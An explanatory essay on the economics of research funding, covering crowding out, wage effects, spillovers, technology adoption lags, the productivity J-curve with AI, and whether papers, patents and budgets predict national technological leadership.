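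Extra government money for research can raise researchers' wages without producing more research. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers, each paid $100,000 a year. Companies employ 600 of them and the government 400. The government then raises its research budget from $40 million to $50 million, but nobody can train new researchers in time. Companies still spend $60 million, so total spending is now $110 million for the same 1,000 people, and the wage rises to $110,000. At that wage, the government can employ about 455 researchers and companies about 545. The extra $10 million has moved 55 researchers from companies to the government and produced no additional research.

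In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised the pay of American scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence. He concluded that ignoring the effect on pay could make research policy look 30% to 50% more effective than it was.

The example exaggerates the problem, because not all research money goes on pay. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federal Investment in Research and Development* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a presentation by economists at the Congressional Budget Office, puts labour's share at 54%. Higher pay also attracts students and foreign researchers, so wages should matter most in the first few years after a budget increase. This is another reason research money may take time to have its full effect.

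Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied defence research in rich countries and reached a more favourable conclusion. Military budgets usually rise because of wars and political tension, and the extra research money goes mainly to industries such as aerospace, whatever their commercial prospects. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, its companies increased their own research spending by roughly 5%. Most of the increase went on hiring more researchers, with little sign of higher pay for existing ones. Clancy reports that a permanent 1% rise in an industry's defence research raised its productivity by about 0.08% in the long run.

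However, the extra researchers may have come from other industries. If aerospace companies hired them from carmakers, research would rise in aerospace but fall in carmaking. A study that compares industries could mistake this shift for crowding in, so the result doesn't fully answer Goolsbee's argument.

Azoulay and colleagues tested whether public money crowds out private money in medical research by counting all company patents in the areas near a grant, including those that cited no publicly funded work. If public money had only replaced private money, the total would not have changed. It rose by 2.7 patents per $10 million of public funding, slightly more than the 2.3 that cited the funded research directly. Both numbers are too uncertain to prove that public funding increased private investment, but complete crowding out looks unlikely. Companies also did not seem to cut back in other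 research areas. They may still have spent less in total, because public research can increase the number of patents each private dollar produces.

On balance, these studies suggest that public research money usually adds to private research, or at least doesn't cancel it out. The wage effect probably makes the gain smaller than the spending figures suggest. These findings apply to increases of ordinary size, since a government that doubled its research budget in two years would run short of researchers much sooner.

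### Why local gains may not add up

A natural experiment measures the gap between those who got money and those who didn't, which can differ greatly from the effect on the whole country. Take the two towns again, each with 100 patents a year. If a new laboratory in A attracts inventors from B who produce 20 patents a year, A will have 120 and B will have 80. An economist comparing the towns would find a gap of 40 patents, but the national total would be unchanged.

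A local comparison can also understate the benefit. Suppose nobody moves, and the laboratory's discoveries help A produce 20 more patents and B 15 more. The comparison shows a gain of only five patents, although the country has gained 35. Local comparisons miss more of the benefit when ideas spread easily, which is a problem because basic research is supposed to produce ideas that anyone can use.

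Kantor and Whalley found that inventors moved towards the places where space industries were growing. They used a model of trade and migration to estimate the effects on other places, and concluded that the local and national effects were about the same. That is reassuring, but the conclusion depends on the model, because nobody can observe how the country would have fared without the space race.

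The same problem arises between countries. Azoulay and colleagues included foreign companies' patents in their count, so some of the 2.7 patents per $10 million may have gone to firms in Switzerland or Japan. Including them makes sense for measuring what the research was worth, but the count doesn't show how much of the benefit stayed in the United States.

Myers and Lanahan found that about 60% of the additional patents by other inventors were in the United States. So for every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced about 1.8 in the United States and 1.2 abroad. Including the recipients' own, the United States got 2.8 of every 4 patents, or 70%.

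This supports the idea that a country keeps much of the benefit of its own research, at least for energy technology in small companies. But inventors in the United States receive roughly half of all American patents, so a 60% share of the spillovers shows only a modest home advantage.

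## How long adoption takes, and whether lags are shortening

In the case histories of computing, most of the delay came after someone had a product to sell. Economic historians have studied this later delay most closely for electricity and computers, which both spread for decades before national productivity rose noticeably.

### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) puts the share at about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. The share did not pass half until around 1920.

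Productivity growth in American manufacturing surged just as late, starting 38 years after the first power stations. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that total factor productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

A steam-powered factory had a large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts. The bigger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work. The building could be lighter because it didn't have to hold up heavy shafts. Owners could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

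Few owners wanted to replace a factory that still worked, so many waited until they needed a new one. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when regional power companies' prices fell substantially.

Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced each other. If so, the 38 years partly reflect how long the labour market took to change.

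### The missing computer productivity

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers since the 1950s, but by one measure that David cites, total factor productivity grew by only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989, down from about 1.4% a year in the decades before.

Some economists blamed the slowdown on the statistics, since the output of a bank or a hospital is hard to measure. David accepts that official figures understated growth, but the growing share of such industries in the economy explains only about 12% of the slowdown. Others pointed out that computers were still a small part of what businesses owned. Computers provided about 0.6% of the services that companies got from all their equipment in 1979, and 14% in 1990. By this measure, computers in the late 1980s had spread about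 as far as electric motors had in factories around 1900.

David also thought companies were using computers badly. Many offices added personal computers to their mainframes without changing how people worked, much as factory owners had attached electric motors to old shafts.

Productivity growth finally picked up in the late 1990s. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Smith writes that a boom driven by information technology was already well under way by then.

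The lag to this boom was about 45 years if counted from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s, but about 25 if counted from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. Computers were therefore slower than electricity by the first count and much faster by the second.

David warned against using his comparison to make forecasts. He showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has spread more than halfway, which was a good reason not to give up on computers in 1990. But technologies that will never raise productivity much also look disappointing for their first 30 years, and historians rarely write about them.

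### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains the missing productivity more precisely. When a company adopts a major new technology, it also has to retrain its staff and redesign its work. Statisticians count the wages for this as a cost, but they mostly don't count the improved organisation as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first. Later the company benefits from this uncounted asset, and measured productivity rises above its true level.

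Suppose a company has 100 workers, who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and build an online ordering system. They then return to their old jobs, and for the next five years the system helps the company sell an extra $500,000 of goods a year, after which it becomes obsolete.

| Years | Goods produced ($ million) | Uncounted investment ($ million) | Measured productivity | True productivity |
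|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1–2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3–7 | 10.5 | 0 | 105 | 100 |
| After | 10.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The company spends $2 million and gets back $2.5 million, a return of just under 7% a year. That is an ordinary investment, like buying a machine, so true productivity never changes. But the official figures would show productivity falling 10%, then recovering to 5% above its starting level.

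For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result for the error in growth can be written in simplified form as

true growth − measured growth = m × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the uncounted investment that goes with each dollar of counted investment in the technology, and s is counted investment as a share of output. The growth rates of investment and the existing capital stock are g_I and g_K. Suppose companies spend 1% of output on the technology, and another $2 that goes uncounted for every dollar counted. If investment grows 40% a year and the stock 15%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points. If investment growth later drops to 5% and nothing else changes, they overstate it by 0.2 points.

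Nobody can observe m directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect training and systems that accountants leave out. With this method, they found that American productivity was 11.3% higher than official measures showed at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The gap was apparently still growing after half a century of business computing, which makes the later, rising part of the curve hard to test.

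Share prices can also be high because a company has little competition or because investors are too optimistic. This is a particular problem for AI. Furman (2026) notes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. If part of that rise is a bubble, the method would count that part as hidden capital.

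### AI in 2026

Consumers have adopted AI quickly, and leading AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year within four years of ChatGPT's release. Estimates of how many businesses use it vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports from Census Bureau data that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Fortune put the Census figure at a quarter in December 2026. But American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries around the end of 2025, in which 69% of businesses used AI.

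Both figures could be right if large companies use AI more and the executive survey includes more of them. If a town had 90 two-person shops and ten 100-person companies, and only the ten companies used AI, then 10% of firms would use it but 85% of workers would have an employer that did.

Neither survey figure shows how much difference AI makes to a firm. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains were smaller than executives perceived. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

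Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%. He used a forecasting model that Federal Reserve staff developed. By the third quarter, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Including the stock market boom, which makes people feel richer and spend more, raises the estimated effect to about 0.6%.

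This 0.3% is the effect of spending money on buildings and computers, not an early return on AI research. Furman's model would give the same figure if the data centres turned out to be useless. He leaves out productivity gains because the signs of them are "debatable and not large".

In July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Output per hour grew by about 14% over that period, based on his figure of 2.1% a year. He said some companies have become less productive because they pay people to work out how to use AI, most haven't started using it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have already gained a lot.

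Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic about the timing. He thinks the United States is moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also sees signs of AI in revised national figures. But Carollo and colleagues find that most of the recent pickup in productivity began before generative AI spread. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that none of the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from total factor productivity, and that his calculation for 2026 was negative.

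The J-curve can't settle this argument, because its supporters can attribute weak productivity to ongoing investment and strong productivity to returns on earlier investment. Brynjolfsson's own formula also fits rather poorly with the idea that those returns showed up in 2025. Under the formula, official figures should overstate productivity growth only once investment is growing more slowly than the capital stock, and spending on data centres was still rising fast in 2026. Companies' spending on reorganisation may follow a different path, but nobody measures it well enough to tell. A better test would be to follow individual companies and see whether those that reorganised first are also the first to become more productive.

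Rinehart (2026) drew on David's history in testimony to the US Senate in June, arguing that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only if manufacturers were willing to redesign theirs. AI may need less rebuilding, since office workers can use it on the computers they already have. But a hospital that uses AI to write its letters faster, and changes nothing else, has done roughly what factory owners did when they attached an electric motor to the old shafts.

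### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Lags are useful for forecasting only if they are stable or at least change predictably. The longest records suggest that adoption has sped up. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster than old ones.

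Nobody recorded the day when each technology arrived in each country, so economists estimate it from how use grew afterwards. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 study for the UN's intellectual property agency, describe the basic curve as

log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

In this equation, t is the current year, τ is the year the technology was invented and D is the adoption lag. Use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so the bend in the curve indicates when it arrived. Fink and colleagues applied this method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

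| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Digital technologies have spread fast, but solar power took longer to spread than electricity did, and electric cars took almost as long as cars. The figure for electric cars starts from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although Americans were already driving electric cars around 1900. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure and policy may explain the difference between energy and digital technologies.

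The newest lags look shorter than they are because the data end in 2023, which rules out any 4G lag longer than 14 years. The 4G average also comes from only 32 countries, and the 4G figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The study also selects for success, because it covers only technologies that became widespread.

The trend is a poor guide to the future even without these problems. Fink and colleagues find that for each year later a technology was invented, the lag is about 0.7% shorter in rich countries and 1.2% shorter in developing ones. Extending both trends to a technology invented in 2022 gives a lag of about 10 years in rich countries and about 8 in developing ones. That is hard to believe, since rich countries have almost always adopted first. Differences between technologies also explain about twice as much of the variation in lags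 as differences between countries, so a forecaster would need to know what kind of technology the research will lead to.

A technology can arrive in a country early and still not be widely used. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling behind in how widely they use them. AI arrived almost everywhere within months of ChatGPT's release, because people could reach it through phones and computers they already owned. As these studies measure it, AI's adoption lag is close to zero in many countries, but this measure has little to do with productivity.

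### From science to clean-energy patents

Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020) found in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* that the average lag from the publication of a scientific paper to a clean-energy patent had risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s.

Some of that increase may not be a real delay. Old papers are easier to find now that journals are online, so inventors may cite older work without taking longer to invent. There is also more old research on solar cells and batteries to cite than there was in 1985. But this lag at least hasn't shortened as adoption lags have. Clean energy also needs science more than most energy technology does, according to Perrons and colleagues.

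Their data come from before the recent advances in AI, which could shorten this stretch.

### Whether AI shortens the research

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can break down and give infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That may understate the work involved, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even so, the AI took days to finish solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

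Carollo and colleagues cite this result as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. Their other examples are AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and AI tools that write code for AI researchers. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models about three times as efficient each year. In AI itself, a faster experiment can lead to a better product within months, because the same laboratory runs the experiment and sells the product.

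Elsewhere, the research may be a small part of the wait. Engineers have designed aircraft with the Navier–Stokes equations for decades without knowing whether the equations' solutions could break down, so the proof will probably not lead to new aircraft any sooner. AlphaFold can save a biologist months of laboratory work on a protein's shape, but a drug that acts on the protein still needs years of trials in patients. A power company with a better reactor design still has to get permission to build the reactor and then build it.

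The different kinds of evidence cover different stretches of the process, which is why they can point in opposite directions:

| Evidence | Counts from | Counts to | Change in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI results in mathematics | Open question | Proof | Much shorter |
| Perrons and colleagues | Scientific paper | Clean-energy patent | Longer, from about 5 to 8 years |
| Comin and Hobijn; Fink and colleagues | Invention | Arrival in a country | Shorter, especially for digital technology |
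| David; David and Wright | First commercial use | Surge in productivity | Depends on the starting date |

If AI makes only some stages faster, the whole lag becomes

new lag = L × (1 − f + f ÷ k)

L is the old lag, f is the share of it that AI affects, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. In the invented 30-year timeline from a grant to national productivity, the first seven years led to a patent. If AI made those seven years ten times faster, the total would fall only to 23.7 years. Even if everything before the first product took no time, 18 years would remain. Halving those 18 years would save nine years, compared with 6.3 from the tenfold speed-up of research.

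Real delays also overlap, which can make faster research worth even less. If an AI had discovered backpropagation in 1958, neural networks would still have needed faster chips. The AI might have helped design those too, but somebody would still have had to build the factories.

The best reason to expect a bigger change is that AI can do some of the work of adoption. For example, it can write the software that connects a company's old systems, or teach employees a new procedure. It's uncertain whether managers will then reorganise faster, since they may hesitate for reasons that have little to do with the cost of software. Surveys from 2026 show widespread but limited use of AI, and don't yet show managers reorganising faster.

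This uncertainty affects forecasts based on research budgets. In the earlier example of two countries that swap budgets, the new leader in spending took the lead in research stock after 18 years. If AI halved every lag, the change would come after about nine years, and a forecast based on the historical lag would put it nine years too late. If AI saved only the six years or so of research time in the 30-year timeline, the forecast would be off by about six years.

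## Whether budgets, papers and patents predict market leadership

A forecast of technological leadership can look good even when it is worthless. Suppose an institute predicts that a country will lead in 16 of 20 industries. Twenty years later the country leads in eight of those 16, and the institute publishes a report on its eight successes. But the country also leads in two of the four industries where the institute predicted it wouldn't. The country leads in half of each group, so the forecast was no help.

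A fair test of whether an indicator predicts market leadership requires choosing the indicator before the outcome is known, stating what should happen and by when, and counting failures as well as successes. It also helps to compare the forecast with a simple one, such as that today's leaders will still lead in 20 years. Nobody appears to have done all this for national research budgets or paper counts over 20 to 30 years. The closest substitutes are a statistical study of many countries and the records of a few individual countries.

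### Patents, papers and exports

Pugliese, Cimini and colleagues (2017), in *Unfolding the innovation system for the development of countries*, asked whether the things a country is good at today predict what it will export later. For each year, they marked the activities in which each country did better than the world average, out of about 300 scientific fields, 600 types of patent and 1,000 exported products. They then took pairs of activities, such as computing patents and desktop computer exports, and measured how closely the second followed the first:

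B = (1 ÷ u) × Σ M(c) ÷ d(c)

The sum covers the u countries that are strong in the first activity. M(c) is 1 if country c is strong in the second activity in the later year, and 0 if it isn't. Dividing by d(c), the number of products the country is strong in, gives less weight to countries that export nearly everything. For example, three countries might be strong in computing patents. If one is later strong in 10 products including desktop computers, another is strong in 20 including desktop computers, and the third isn't strong in desktop computers, B is (1/10 + 1/20 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.05.

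Pugliese and colleagues compared these numbers with randomised data, in which about 1% of pairs would look significant by chance. Patents were clearly the best predictor of later exports, and scientific fields were the worst. The connection between patents and exports was strongest after about 20 years. They suggest that a country can't easily keep the benefit of its papers, because inventors anywhere can read them.

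This is the best evidence that any research indicator predicts markets decades ahead, and it favours patents over scientific papers. But the study's data on papers covered only 1996 to 2013, too short a period to detect a 20-year delay between papers and exports. The study also measured what countries specialise in rather than how much they do, so a country that doubled its research in every field would look the same. Finally, export figures count the full value of a computer even when the exporting country only assembled it.

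### Japan

The political scientist Daniel Okimoto reports that Japan made less than 5% of the world's cars around the early 1960s and 30% by 1980, while the American share fell from over 50% to 21%. He also reports that Japan's share of colour televisions rose from almost nothing to over 50%.

Counting scientific papers would not have predicted this. Even in the 1980s, Japan's papers had "barely average citation performance", according to *The Growth of Japanese Science and Technology*. But by 1984 Japanese inventors were getting more American patents than inventors from Britain, France and West Germany combined.

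Patents gave little advance warning, though. The National Academies' *Japan's Growing Technological Capability* (1992) cites an estimate that Japanese patenting in the United States, relative to population, rose by more than 650% between 1963–1968 and 1980–1985. Japanese companies were taking over the car and television markets in roughly the same years. Research spending also grew alongside the economy, and companies provided most of the money. So budgets and patents rose at the same time as market share, and papers did not reflect the change.

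Citation counts may have understated the quality of Japanese science. *The link between countries' economic and scientific wealth has a complex dependence* (2021) suggests that research that helps industry make small improvements can be excellent but attract few citations. Japan patents more inventions relative to the size of its economy than any other country, counting only those patented in America, Europe and Japan.

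Japan's patents were a poor guide to its later market position. The National Academies' *Maximizing U.S. Interests in Science and Technology Relations with Japan* (1997) reported that Japanese inventors received about a quarter of American patents and that Japan led the world in several kinds of high-technology exports. But Japanese companies' share of world semiconductor sales fell from around half in the late 1980s to around a tenth by 2019.

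### Britain and continental Europe

In 1995 the European Commission complained that Europe was good at science but bad at turning it into products, a problem that became known as the European paradox. The economist Giovanni Dosi and two colleagues disputed this in 2006, arguing that Europe was behind the United States in the most influential science and that its companies were also weaker. If they are right, there is no paradox, because Europe's position in markets is consistent with its position in science.

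Artificial intelligence seems to fit the Commission's account better. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that Europe produced 11% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and received nearly 20% of the citations, more than the United States. Yet Europe received only 3% of AI patents, and it produced two of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025. The research group Epoch AI decides which models are notable, partly by whether they set new records. Patents predicted Europe's small share of notable models better than papers did, though the patent figure is low partly because Europe doesn't allow patents on computer programs as such.

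Japan published 4.2% of the world's natural science papers in 2016–2018 and Britain 4.1%, according to *China Overtakes US to Rank Top for Science Papers*. But Japan received about seven times as many AI patents per person as Britain in 2024. Neither country leads in AI products, although Britain comes closer than one would expect from these figures. DeepMind, one of the world's best AI laboratories, is in London, but Google has owned it since 2014, and Stanford HAI counts its models under Google.

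Europe also has big commercial successes. Airbus competes with Boeing on equal terms, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. So the claim that "Europe can't commercialise" is too broad, and a forecaster would need to know which industries it applies to.

### Canada

Canada helped keep neural network research alive, and Stanford HAI still counted 31,450 AI authors and inventors there in 2025. That is about a seventh of the US total, and Canada has about an eighth of the US population. But Canada released one notable model that year, compared with 50 from the United States, and the companies with tens of billions of dollars in AI revenue are American.

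A forecaster who looked at Canada's funding in 2004 would have picked the right technology but misjudged who would earn the most from it. This is the clearest case in AI of research paying off after the expected delay, about 20 years, but in another country.

Canada did benefit from its spending. Its universities are among the best places to study AI, and American companies employ many people in Toronto and Montreal. Nobody has added up those benefits, so we can't say whether Canada got back more than it spent.

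### China

Defenders of research indicators cite China most often. Kennedy reports in *China’s High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts* that China's research spending, adjusted for prices, rose from $33 billion in 2000 to slightly more than America's in 2024. Agarwal, citing the National Science Board's indicators, reports that China passed the United States in scientific papers in 2017 and by 2024 was publishing 31% of the world total, compared with America's 12%.

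Even the growth in papers was hard to time. *Macro-level Indicators of the Relations between Research Funding and Research Output* (2009) extended the trend and found that China could match the United States in number of papers by 2014. The forecast was good but off by about three years, though part of the gap may come from different databases. Predicting papers from earlier papers is also much easier than predicting markets.

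Market results have been less uniform. Kennedy considers medicines the biggest surprise among China's successes, with 30% of new innovative drugs now coming from the country. Chinese companies also lead in 5G mobile networks, and Huawei is the largest contributor to the technical standards. In both industries, research spending and the number of papers rose before the market success.

China has fallen short in airliners. Its state aircraft maker delivered 15 C919 jets in 2025, against an original target of 75, and nearly every critical system in the plane comes from abroad. In semiconductors, China has advanced in simpler chips and recently in memory and AI chips, but foreign companies still lead in design, advanced manufacturing and chipmaking equipment.

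In solar power, market leadership may have come before research leadership. Chinese companies became the largest producers of solar cells in about 2008, when American researchers still led in almost every technology that later trackers cover. China's papers on solar cells then grew along with its existing industry. The indicators therefore preceded market leadership in some industries, followed it in at least one, and failed to predict it in aircraft.

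Kennedy's explanation for China's success in medicines also casts doubt on budgets as a predictor of market leadership. He gives most of the credit to people who studied in the West, worked for leading drug companies there and then went home, so some of the research spending behind China's drug industry was American and European.

### A tracker that counts papers

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) runs the best-known tracker of national research. For each of 74 technologies, it calculates each country's share of the 10% most cited papers from the last five years. In the 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, China came first in 69 technologies. ASPI says that these counts indicate a country's future level of technology, not its current one.

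It also rates 41 technologies as having a high risk of monopoly, meaning that the leading country publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as the next one and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. "Monopoly" is an odd word for a lead in publishing, because anyone can read a published paper, while a company with a monopoly can refuse to sell.

The tracker ranks China first in 69 of 74 cases, so nearly any market China wins will match its ranking. Failures will be more informative, and aircraft engines are a possible one. According to ASPI's *Research* help page, China produces about 75% of high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines, up from almost none in 2005. Yet an expert quoted in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, Nature, 2025) said that Chinese engines still don't match the best American and European ones in performance, reliability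 or durability. They may catch up, but ASPI sets no date by which they should.

ASPI's older data allow a rough test over about 20 years. According to Coughter, the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies then covered in 2003–2007, and China led in fewer than 5%, or at most three. Chinese companies are now the largest producers of solar panels, batteries, small drones and rare-earth magnets, and they refine most of the world's critical minerals. The tracker has a category for each of these five. Since China led in at most three categories in the early rankings, someone who used them to predict today's leaders would have been wrong about at least two of the five, and probably more.

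This test is not quite fair to ASPI, which didn't publish a tracker in 2007. A careful reader might also have noticed how fast China's share was growing. But the indicator would then be growth rather than rank, and it would need the same test.

The tracker also places Iran in the top five for eight technologies and shows that it has overtaken the United States in smart materials and biofuels, though few people expect Iranian companies to dominate those markets. ASPI itself wrote in its *AUKUS relevant technologies top 10 country snapshot* (2023) that turning research into technology also takes investment, manufacturing and the right policies.

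### How the choice of method picks the winner

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advises against treating research output as a measure of innovation or technological leadership. It also looks at patents, investment and market shares. To check how much ASPI's results depend on method, CSET repeated part of the analysis with its own data for 2018 to 2022.

CSET used a larger collection of papers than ASPI, including Chinese-language ones, and a different way of deciding which papers belong to a field. It also gave full credit to every country with an author on a paper, while ASPI divides the credit. If a paper has three Chinese authors and one American, CSET counts one paper for each country, and ASPI counts 0.75 for China and 0.25 for the United States. CSET found that Americans had produced more of the highly cited work in machine learning and in language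 processing. ASPI had put China ahead in machine learning and found the two countries about equal in language processing.

Dividing the credit for papers matters because American and Chinese researchers work together so much. In 2021, 28% of America's highly cited AI papers had a Chinese co-author, and 17% of China's had an American one.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, relies on both papers and company spending. ITIF's *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* calls scientific publications a key indicator of Chinese leadership. Its figures come from ASPI, so it isn't an independent source.

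Long (2026), in *Tracking R&D Leadership*, did separate work for the foundation on what large companies in nine advanced industries spend on research. American companies spent $675 billion in 2024 and Chinese companies $165 billion. Long then adjusts for pay, since $100,000 employs 2.3 times as many researchers in China, and leaves out software and drugs. On that basis Chinese companies spent $268 billion and American ones $220 billion. (The report's summary calls this a 6% lead. It is a lead of six percentage points in world share, or 22%.)

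Both steps are open to question. American companies have expanded their research most in software and drugs, so leaving those industries out removes much of the American strength. The pay adjustment treats all research costs, including equipment, as 2.3 times lower in China. If it applied only to labour, which the Congressional Budget Office estimates is 54% of the cost, the Chinese figure would be about $197 billion, and American companies would still be ahead.

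Long also argues that Chinese companies need less research of their own because they use, and sometimes steal, foreign technology. This may well be true, but it weakens the case for her indicator, because a company's own research budget is a poor predictor of its success if it can succeed with other people's research.

CSIS's *Competing with China's Public R&D Model* reports that Chinese businesses spent 95% as much on research as American ones in 2023. In Long's totals for 2024, the figure is 24%. CSIS's figure apparently covers all businesses and adjusts for price differences between the countries. Long's covers only the largest research spenders in nine industries, assigns each company to the country where it has its headquarters, and uses market exchange rates.

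### American and Chinese AI

China published 36% of the world's AI papers in 2025 and the United States 12%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). Stanford HAI's estimates for 2024 are lower, at 18% and 7%, mainly because it could not tell where 39% of the papers came from. Without those papers, its figures are 29% and 12%.

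The United States still leads China in highly cited AI papers, but by less than before. American researchers contributed to 64 of the 100 most cited papers of 2021 and 46 of the top 100 of 2024. For China, the numbers were 33 and 41.

China leads by even more in patents. It received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, while the United States received 12%. But American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents between 2010 and 2024, compared with 30% for Chinese patents. Older patents have had more time to be cited, which favours the United States.

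These counts depend on how one defines an AI patent. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise AI patents and found that the Chinese patent office granted 183,302 in 2023. That is about 50% more than Stanford HAI found worldwide for that year. Fang and colleagues also tested the US patent office's own method and report that it missed over 60% of AI patents, and that about 60% of the patents it picked were not about AI.

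The two sources disagree about which country learns more from the other. Stanford HAI says American patents often cite Chinese ones, while Chinese patents cite American ones much less often. Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI inventors rely more on recent American technology. They adjust for the number of patents available to cite, which seems better when one country has several times as many as the other.

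China leads the United States by a wide margin in papers and patents, but not in top models. American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025, and Chinese organisations released 30. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The strongest public models are still American at the end of the year.

Computing power fits these results better than the number of papers does. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. American models have generally used more computing power in training than Chinese ones, although recent American figures are estimates because the companies no longer disclose how much they use.

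| Measure | Year | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital received by companies (Agarwal) | 2024 | 20% |
| Research by large companies in nine industries (Long) | 2024 | 24% |
| Citations to AI patents (Stanford HAI) | 2010–2024 | 57% |
| Notable AI models (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 60% |
| University research spending (CSIS) | 2023 | 74% |
| All research spending (Agarwal) | 2024 | 102% |
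| New science and engineering doctorates (Agarwal) | 2022 and 2023 | 118% |
| Scientific papers (Agarwal) | 2024 | 258% |
| AI patents granted (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | about 615% |

Someone could use accurate figures from this table to argue that China is far behind or far ahead, so it matters to choose the indicator beforehand.

### Targets, subsidies and citation circles

When officials reward people for raising a number, it usually rises even if what it measures does not. Chinese universities paid researchers for publishing in international journals, and local governments subsidised patent applications. Schmid, in *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*, cites research that found the payments led to a glut of low-quality papers, and that American patents get 2.25 times as many citations as Chinese ones. The Chinese government has since told universities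 to stop paying cash for papers and local governments to phase out patent subsidies.

Schmid's remedy for patents is to look at how many countries an inventor files in, because applying abroad costs money and few people would bother for a worthless idea:

adjusted patents = patents × (country's average number of filings per invention ÷ world average)

If one country has 10,000 patents with 1.2 filings each, another has 4,000 with four each, and the world average is two, the adjusted figures are 6,000 and 8,000, so the second country moves ahead. The method is sensible, but it can undervalue patents from countries with huge home markets, because companies there have less reason to file abroad, however good their inventions are.

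Counting only highly cited papers helps with quality, but citation counts can be distorted. Some researchers agree to cite each other, and in 2023 Clarivate, a company that lists the world's most cited scientists, excluded more than 1,000 candidates over signs of manipulation and misconduct. Even honest citation favours countries with many researchers because, as Wang Yanbo of the University of Hong Kong told You, researchers tend to cite their compatriots.

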